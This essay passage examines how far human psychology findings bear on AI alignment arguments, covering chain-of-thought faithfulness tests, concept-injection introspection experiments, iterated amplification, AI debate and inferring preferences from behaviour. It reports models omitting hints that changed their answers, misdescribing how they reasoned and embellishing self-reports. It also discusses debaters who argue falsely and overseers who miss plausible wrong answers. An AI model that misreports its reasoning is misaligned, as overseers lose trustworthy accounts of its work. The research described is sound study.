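Most of the human experiments studied explanations that people gave after choosing, so the explanations can't have affected the choice. A model's chain of thought comes before its answer and is part of the input that produces it, which makes it more like a person thinking aloud while solving a problem. Psychologists distinguish thinking aloud from explaining a solution afterwards, when people forget much of what they thought and make up part of the explanation.

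Because the chain of thought is an input to the model's answer, researchers can edit it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. Suppose a model writes that a train travelling for three hours at 80 kilometres an hour covers 240 kilometres. The experimenter changes 240 to 250 and lets the model continue. If it answers 250, the written number mattered. An answer of 240 is harder to interpret, because the model may have worked out the distance separately or noticed the mistake. Models often reach the right answer despite such edits. *Lie to Me* reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

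An editing test can't show that the chain includes everything that influenced the answer. A hint might affect which arguments a model writes down, and those arguments might then lead it to the hinted answer. Deleting them would change the answer, so the chain would pass the test even though the hint appears nowhere in it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* notes the further objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally.

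Still, this is a much more direct test than psychologists have for people. Johansson and colleagues could switch the photograph after someone had chosen, but they couldn't change a thought that had led to the choice.

### Reports about internal states

A model could also have some access to its own internal activity, apart from the text it has written. To test this, Anthropic researchers developed a method called concept injection. They find the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the network while the model is answering an unrelated question. They tell the model that someone may have injected a thought and ask whether it notices one. Because the researchers know what they added, they can check the model's report.

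*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in these 2025 experiments, models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time and almost never reported an injection that hadn't happened, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In the capital-letters example, Opus 4.1 reported a thought before it had written anything about capital letters that could have revealed the injection. It also called the thought "overly intense", which the researchers suspect was an embellishment suggested by the prompt. A report can therefore be right about the main fact and still contain invented details.

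Another of the experiments resembles studies of choice blindness. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Its judgment of what it had intended therefore depended on that earlier activity as well as the text.

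An injection could simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a test without yes-or-no answers in which a model still did better than chance. It also reports other researchers' argument that an injected concept isn't directly connected to the idea of an injection. A pattern for bread might make a model write about bread, but that alone wouldn't make it report that someone had interfered with it.

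Noticing that something is wrong takes less self-knowledge than identifying it. *Latent Introspection* describes work in which models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a matching change to their input text, which suggests they were detecting oddness in general. In the paper's own experiments, the open model Qwen-32B normally denied the injections in its answers, even though the probabilities it gave to possible answers showed that it had registered them. This resembles the case of the people who noticed a switched photograph and said nothing, but those people could explain afterwards why. A shift in probabilities doesn't show that the model was holding anything back.

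*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that in one study, a small amount of extra training raised the detection rate for injected concepts that weren't in the training examples to as much as 95.5 percent. The 20 percent rate is therefore not a fixed limit on what models can report. It also doesn't measure how often a model's other descriptions of itself are true, because detecting an injected concept is a narrow skill.

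### If the human findings fell away

The findings about how models explain themselves would hold even if everyone in the choice blindness experiments had secretly noticed the switch and the interpreter turned out to be peculiar to a few patients. Models would still leave out hints that had changed their answers, since researchers established this by adding and removing the hints. Claude 3.5 Haiku would still have misdescribed how it did addition. The evidence that models sometimes detect an injected concept and the results of editing a chain of thought wouldn't change either.

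The human findings matter more to claims about *why* models misreport their reasons. One possible cause is a separate process that invents plausible stories, which fits the addition example fairly well. A model's failure to mention a hint could have a different cause. Chua and Evans found evidence that training with reward models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them, makes responses less faithful. If that is the cause, developers could change the scoring, but those who relied on the explanation from split-brain patients would look for an interpreter that may not exist.

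Calling these reports "confabulation" also implies that the model is sincere, which none of the experiments tested. The hint experiments show only that the stated reasons were incomplete or wrong. Even with people, Grassi and colleagues needed a memory test, a questionnaire and an eye tracker to find out who believed their own explanation.

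## Which alignment arguments need the human finding

The evidence that models misdescribe their own reasoning comes from models, so doubts about the human experiments hardly affect it. Those doubts often matter more for arguments about alignment, because these have premises about how people think, what mistakes they make or what they really want. We can test such an argument by writing out its premises, replacing the contested finding with the weaker claim that survives, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The burnout argument fails this test, because a modest effect of mental fatigue gives little reason to think that years of deception would disable a person. Shard theory mostly passes, since it draws on neuroscience and reinforcement learning rather than on the experiments that failed.

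### Slow work that trains a fast model

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification for tasks whose results people can't judge directly, such as designing a complicated transit system (OpenAI's example). *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model for such tasks by combining solutions to easier problems.

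The process starts with a person who answers questions and a model that learns to imitate the answers. The model is a little worse than the person but far faster. In the next step, called amplification, the person answers harder questions by splitting each one into parts, passing the parts to the model and combining its answers. A new model then learns to imitate the person and the old model working together, which is called distillation. The person uses the new model to answer still harder questions.

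Suppose every question splits into five parts. The first model imitates one person's answer. The second imitates a person who consults the first model five times, so it stands in for six human answers (1 + 5). The third stands in for 31 (1 + 5 × 6) and the fifth for 781. If a human answer takes an hour, the fifth model does the equivalent of 781 hours of work in seconds. This is possible only if there is a faster way to reach the same answers, and sometimes there isn't. A large enough tree of people could play perfect chess by checking every line of play, but no fast model could learn to play that well.

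Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this with DeepMind's Go program, which used expert iteration to train a network to predict the move that 1,600 steps of search would choose. The important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won. Christiano and colleagues say their method is closely related to expert iteration but has no external reward. They tested it only on algorithmic problems.

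The proposal doesn't need dual-process theory, even though its loop can be described as System 2 training System 1. *Factored Cognition*, a 2018 talk about a project at the non-profit Ought, comes close to that description when it calls the task "automating deliberation". The proposal needs three premises: that people can answer hard questions better by splitting them up, that a fast model can learn to reproduce the results, and that neither step changes what the system is trying to do. Without dual-process theory, we still have the weaker claim that people work some questions out in steps, which serves the proposal just as well. Sotala's view of deliberation as a chain of fast steps arguably suits it better than the two-system view does.

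Bago and De Neys found that unlimited time raised their participants' accuracy only slightly. This gives little reason to doubt the premise about splitting questions up, because thinking longer about short puzzles like theirs is different from dividing a large problem among many helpers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, has disputed all three premises. He doubted that helpers with a narrow view of a problem could solve it together. His example was agents who each work for a single day, start with arithmetic and have nearly mastered algebra by the evening. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent a calculus-based training method for neural networks, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far intellectual work can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

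Blindly carrying out steps would also be dangerous. In John Searle's thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules for replying in Chinese. The replies might include a restaurant order, but the person can't influence what is ordered. Thousands of decent people each performing one small step of a computation would be in the same position, and their decency would have no effect on what the whole system did. Christiano answered that he doesn't assume good parts make a good whole. He thinks harmful goals come from particular pressures in training, and hopes to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

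Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that although a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, perfect copying may take more ability than outperforming the original. For example, beating a great Go player of the past is easier than imitating that player's style so well that no scholar could tell the difference. An imperfect copy may have faults that nobody notices, since checking that a program solves a Rubik's Cube is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and relies instead on having more capable systems inspect less capable ones and on separate methods for preventing rare but serious failures.

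These objections are serious, as Christiano accepted, but none depends on whether people have two systems. The proposal does need one empirical claim about people, that they can split hard problems into parts that others can solve without seeing the whole. No famous psychology experiment established that claim, so the failed replications haven't weakened it.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Many alignment methods, including iterated amplification, rely on people's judgments. A common approach is to ask people which of two outputs is better and train a model on the answers. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that this can go wrong even if the machine learning works perfectly, because people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and have limited time to think. A system that learned only what people approve of might produce plausible answers that are wrong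 in ways its overseers don't notice. They concluded that alignment research needs experiments on people, and social scientists to design them.

At one point they use dual-process theory, saying that direct answers will mostly reflect Type 1 thinking and that developers should aim for a combination of Type 1 and Type 2. Their conclusion follows without the theory, as long as people are sometimes wrong in predictable directions and their answers depend on how someone asks the question. Anchoring and framing, which both held up in the Many Labs replications, are examples.

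The unreliability of psychology strengthens the case for new experiments. About half of published findings fail to replicate, so developers can't rely on textbooks for which biases their overseers have or how large those biases are. Developers have to test their own overseers on the judgments those overseers will make.

Specific remedies do depend on particular findings. For example, Irving and Askell mention that phrasing questions in terms of frequencies may reduce some biases, so an overseer would read "10 in every 100" instead of "a 10 percent chance". A developer who adopts this advice should check that it works.

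The size of a bias matters most in the method they discuss at length, AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who won. In their example, the systems debate where the user should go on holiday. One recommends Bali, and the other objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow the exchange. The hope is that the most convincing strategy is to give true and useful answers.

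Irving and Askell suspect that debate would help judges above some level of ability reach better conclusions than they could alone, while weaker judges would reward arguments that exploit their biases. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If 101 judges decide independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time when each is right 40 percent of the time. Judges who share a bias don't err independently, so real groups would do less well than the 98 percent suggests. Debate could therefore work if a bias lowers a judge's accuracy from 65 percent to 55, but fail if it lowers it to 45. If the original studies overstated the bias, someone who relied on their effect sizes might reject a method that works.

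When they wrote, AI systems couldn't debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play all the parts. In their prototype, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew while arguing and the single pixel each could reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won in informal play. But a judge could spoil the test by giving both debaters 15 seconds to list details, because a human liar struggles to invent them that fast and an AI might not. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a non-expert judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Letting the judge ask questions fixed this in the next debate.

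These are anecdotes, as the paper makes clear, and they show how much the details matter. Today's models can argue in ordinary language, so researchers no longer need people to play the debaters, but only experiments with people can show how human judges behave.

### Cake on seven days out of ten

An AI could infer what people want from their behaviour instead of asking them. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this by working backwards from behaviour to the reward function, a numerical description of what someone values. The inference needs a behavioural model, a theory of how values lead to choices. The usual theory is that people choose what they value most, apart from random mistakes.

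Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman objected in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) that people's mistakes aren't random. A system that assumes they are would infer that someone who smokes every day values smoking, even if that person wishes to quit. They replaced random error with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a theory in which people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. From a month away, $100 after 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, but changes their mind when the 30th day comes.

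They used the theory to interpret simple stories about where someone eats. One character takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is naive, meaning that she didn't foresee the temptation. Another foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A third chooses doughnuts on two occasions out of three, but takes the long way to the cafe on the other. A model with random errors implied that this third character preferred doughnuts. The new model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of 50 human judges agreed.

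Evans and colleagues present this as the majority view, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The result is better evidence that the stories are ambiguous than that the model reads them correctly.

A simple calculation shows how much the theory of error matters. Suppose someone says they are dieting but eats cake on 7 days out of 10. Let v be how much more they value eating the cake than skipping it, with a negative v meaning they would rather skip it. Let b be the extra pull of having cake in front of them, which isn't part of what they value. A standard formula for noisy choice gives the probability of eating cake as 1/(1 + e^−(v + b)), which equals 70 percent when v + b is about 0.85. The behaviour determines only this sum, so we need an assumption about b to work out v.

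| Assumption about error | Inferred v | What the person values more |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are random (b = 0) | +0.85 | The cake |
| Cake in view is a strong temptation (b = 2) | −1.15 | The diet |
| The person tends to do the opposite of what they value | −0.85 | The diet |
| The person has two goals and no settled way to weigh them | None | Neither |

(The third row reverses the sign of v in the formula and leaves out b.)

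The 2025 paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* supports something like the last row. According to the paper, people often have competing goals they can't fully compare, and the weight they give to each varies from choice to choice. If so, eating cake on seven days need not involve any mistakes.

All four assumptions predict cake on 7 days out of 10, so watching for another 100 days won't help us choose between them. But they lead to different behaviour in an AI that does the shopping. It should buy cake on the first assumption and keep cake out of the house on the second. If the person has no settled preference, it should probably ask each time. The person's statement about dieting doesn't settle which assumption is right either, unless we assume that it is sincere and that it counts for more than the eating.

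Here the human finding does affect the conclusion. If published studies estimate the pull of temptation at 1.2, the inferred v is −0.35, and the AI concludes that the person would rather skip the cake. If a large replication halves the estimate to 0.6, v becomes +0.25, and the AI concludes that the person would rather eat it. A developer who believed the early ego depletion studies might have attributed far too much of the person's choice to exhausted willpower. The general claim that a system needs a good theory of human error holds even if such findings fail to replicate, but a particular claim about what someone values may not.

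Better psychology can reduce this problem but not remove it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology, so every behavioural model will be partly wrong. They cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred values, and more accurate models reduced them. Even with a correct model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, because people can do the same thing for different reasons.

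Inferring a person's preferences is easier in some narrow tasks. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The observer tries to infer how the person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the observer can work out this trade-off exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally, and that uncertain cases make it easier. These conditions limit how the person can go wrong, and the cake example has no such limits.

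### Opposite values that fit the same behaviour

An AI might try to learn both a person's values and their errors from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The AI sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

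Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce what the person does. So whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, the person might have values that make it at least half as bad a mistake as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are three absurd ones:

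- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person values the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of these three explanations is little more than a description of the behaviour plus a short rule. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it explains, so these are close to the minimum length.

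A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. But the most damaging part of their result doesn't depend on it. Take a sensible explanation, reverse the reward function, and reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel out, the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who values their health from someone who values illness and is hopeless at getting it. (The proof assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short, as they are in any ordinary one.)

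More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI can predict everything the person will do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) has a related result about passive records. If two possible people would leave the same records but want different things, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time about one of them. The paper adds that reliable statements of preference, or experiments on the person, could tell the two apart.

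For example, on Monday an AI could offer the dieter a lock that would keep the fridge shut on Saturday. Accepting it is evidence that the dieter values the diet only if Monday's decision reflects their values better than Saturday's. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already covers such cases, because a full description of behaviour includes how someone would respond to the offer.

Psychology's list of biases gave Armstrong and Mindermann a reason to care about irrational agents, but their impossibility result is mathematical and would hold even if none of those biases existed. They still think an AI might be able to learn human values from data if it started with a small set of what they call normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind and didn't get them from observation alone.

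### Whether reflection reveals what people want

The most common normative assumption is that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have after careful reflection. Evans and colleagues use a version of this assumption in their model, where the character's preference is the value of each meal before discounting for delay. *Factored Cognition* aims for choices that people would endorse after deliberation. Irving and Askell consider defining alignment by the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help to avoid their biases. Philosophers call the end point of this kind of reflection reflective equilibrium.

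Experiments can't show that an assistant should serve the dieter's morning plan at the expense of the evening appetite, because that is a claim about which preference ought to count. They could show that the dieter plans in the morning to skip the cake, regrets eating it at night, and would pay for the lock on the fridge. But someone could accept all of this and still hold that the morning plan is anxiety about other people's opinions and that the cake is one of the person's real pleasures. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without some further assumption.

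Even if dual-process theory were proved right and people had a hasty System 1 and a careful System 2, we would still have to decide which of them to serve. We can miss this decision because it seems natural to treat System 2 as the real person and System 1 as interference. If people turned out to have only one system, we could still decide to give more weight to what they want on reflection. The economist Robert Sugden, whom Irving and Askell quote, rejects the picture of a person as a perfectly rational being trapped inside an error-prone shell.

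Whether reflection gives a usable answer is partly an empirical question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles on which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. Some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments for one side. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. If people reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first, there may be no single answer to what a person would want on reflection. Large replications could show how serious this problem is.

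Christiano made a similar point about whole societies when he spoke to Filan on AXRP in 2021. A society that reaches bad values through reflection will be content with them, and no outsider will be there to tell it to try again. If the world with AI and the world without it reached different views of what is good, Christiano wouldn't know which to trust.

We think it is reasonable to give reflective preferences extra weight, especially when people ask for help sticking to them. But developers who build this weighting into a system are making a moral choice and should defend it on moral grounds.

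### Priming on LessWrong

LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, published many early arguments about AI alignment alongside essays on human bias, some of which used research on priming. According to the forum's own page on the replication crisis, early posts cited results that later failed to replicate, with priming given as the example. But "priming" covers very different findings, so it matters which ones the essays used.

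Yudkowsky's *Priming and Contamination* (2007) opens with semantic priming, then describes an anchoring experiment. People asked whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 5°C recognised words like "snow" faster, while those asked about 20°C recognised words like "sun" faster. The essay also reports that shop signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" lead people to buy more. It doesn't mention the best-known priming result that failed to replicate, in which students walked more slowly after reading words about old age.

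Semantic priming and anchoring have held up well. The claim about shop signs is less secure, because it comes from a 1998 paper co-written by Brian Wansink, and Cornell later found that he had committed academic misconduct. The paper could still be right, but the effect needs independent support.

The essay's weak point is its conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that an idea, once in someone's head, primes information compatible with it and so helps itself persist, which makes confirmation bias part of our "hardware". He claims that a single fleeting image is enough to start this process. None of the experiments in the essay measured the steps between recognising a word a few hundredths of a second sooner and reaching a different decision. One reader asked why an idea wouldn't also prime the evidence against it, since that is related to the idea too. Yudkowsky's explanation of confirmation bias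 would have been doubtful even if every priming study had replicated.

Another reader suggested that shoppers might take "Limit 12" as a hint that the price is unusually good. Someone replied in the comments that anchoring also occurs when people watch a wheel of fortune produce the number. That is a good point about anchoring, but it doesn't show that the signs work the same way.

The findings that survived still support the advice to form your own estimate before you look at someone else's, but they no longer support the idea that almost any passing cue can settle what we believe. *Priming effects are fake, but framing effects are real*, an essay that Matrice Jacobine shared on LessWrong in 2025, says people once treated priming and framing as evidence for the broad claim that subtle influences easily sway human judgment. That claim has lost much of its support, while framing has held up.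 Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually* makes a similar point about cognitive biases in general, that they are real and replicate well but some writers oversold them as controlling every part of life.

*Priming and Contamination* draws no conclusions about AI. A writer who wanted to use human bias to argue for a conclusion about AI, for example that people will misjudge its risks, could cite anchoring and framing and leave out social priming. The writer would then have to show that one of those biases affects the judgment in question, and in which direction. Anchoring could make people's estimates of the risk too high or too low, depending on which number they heard first.
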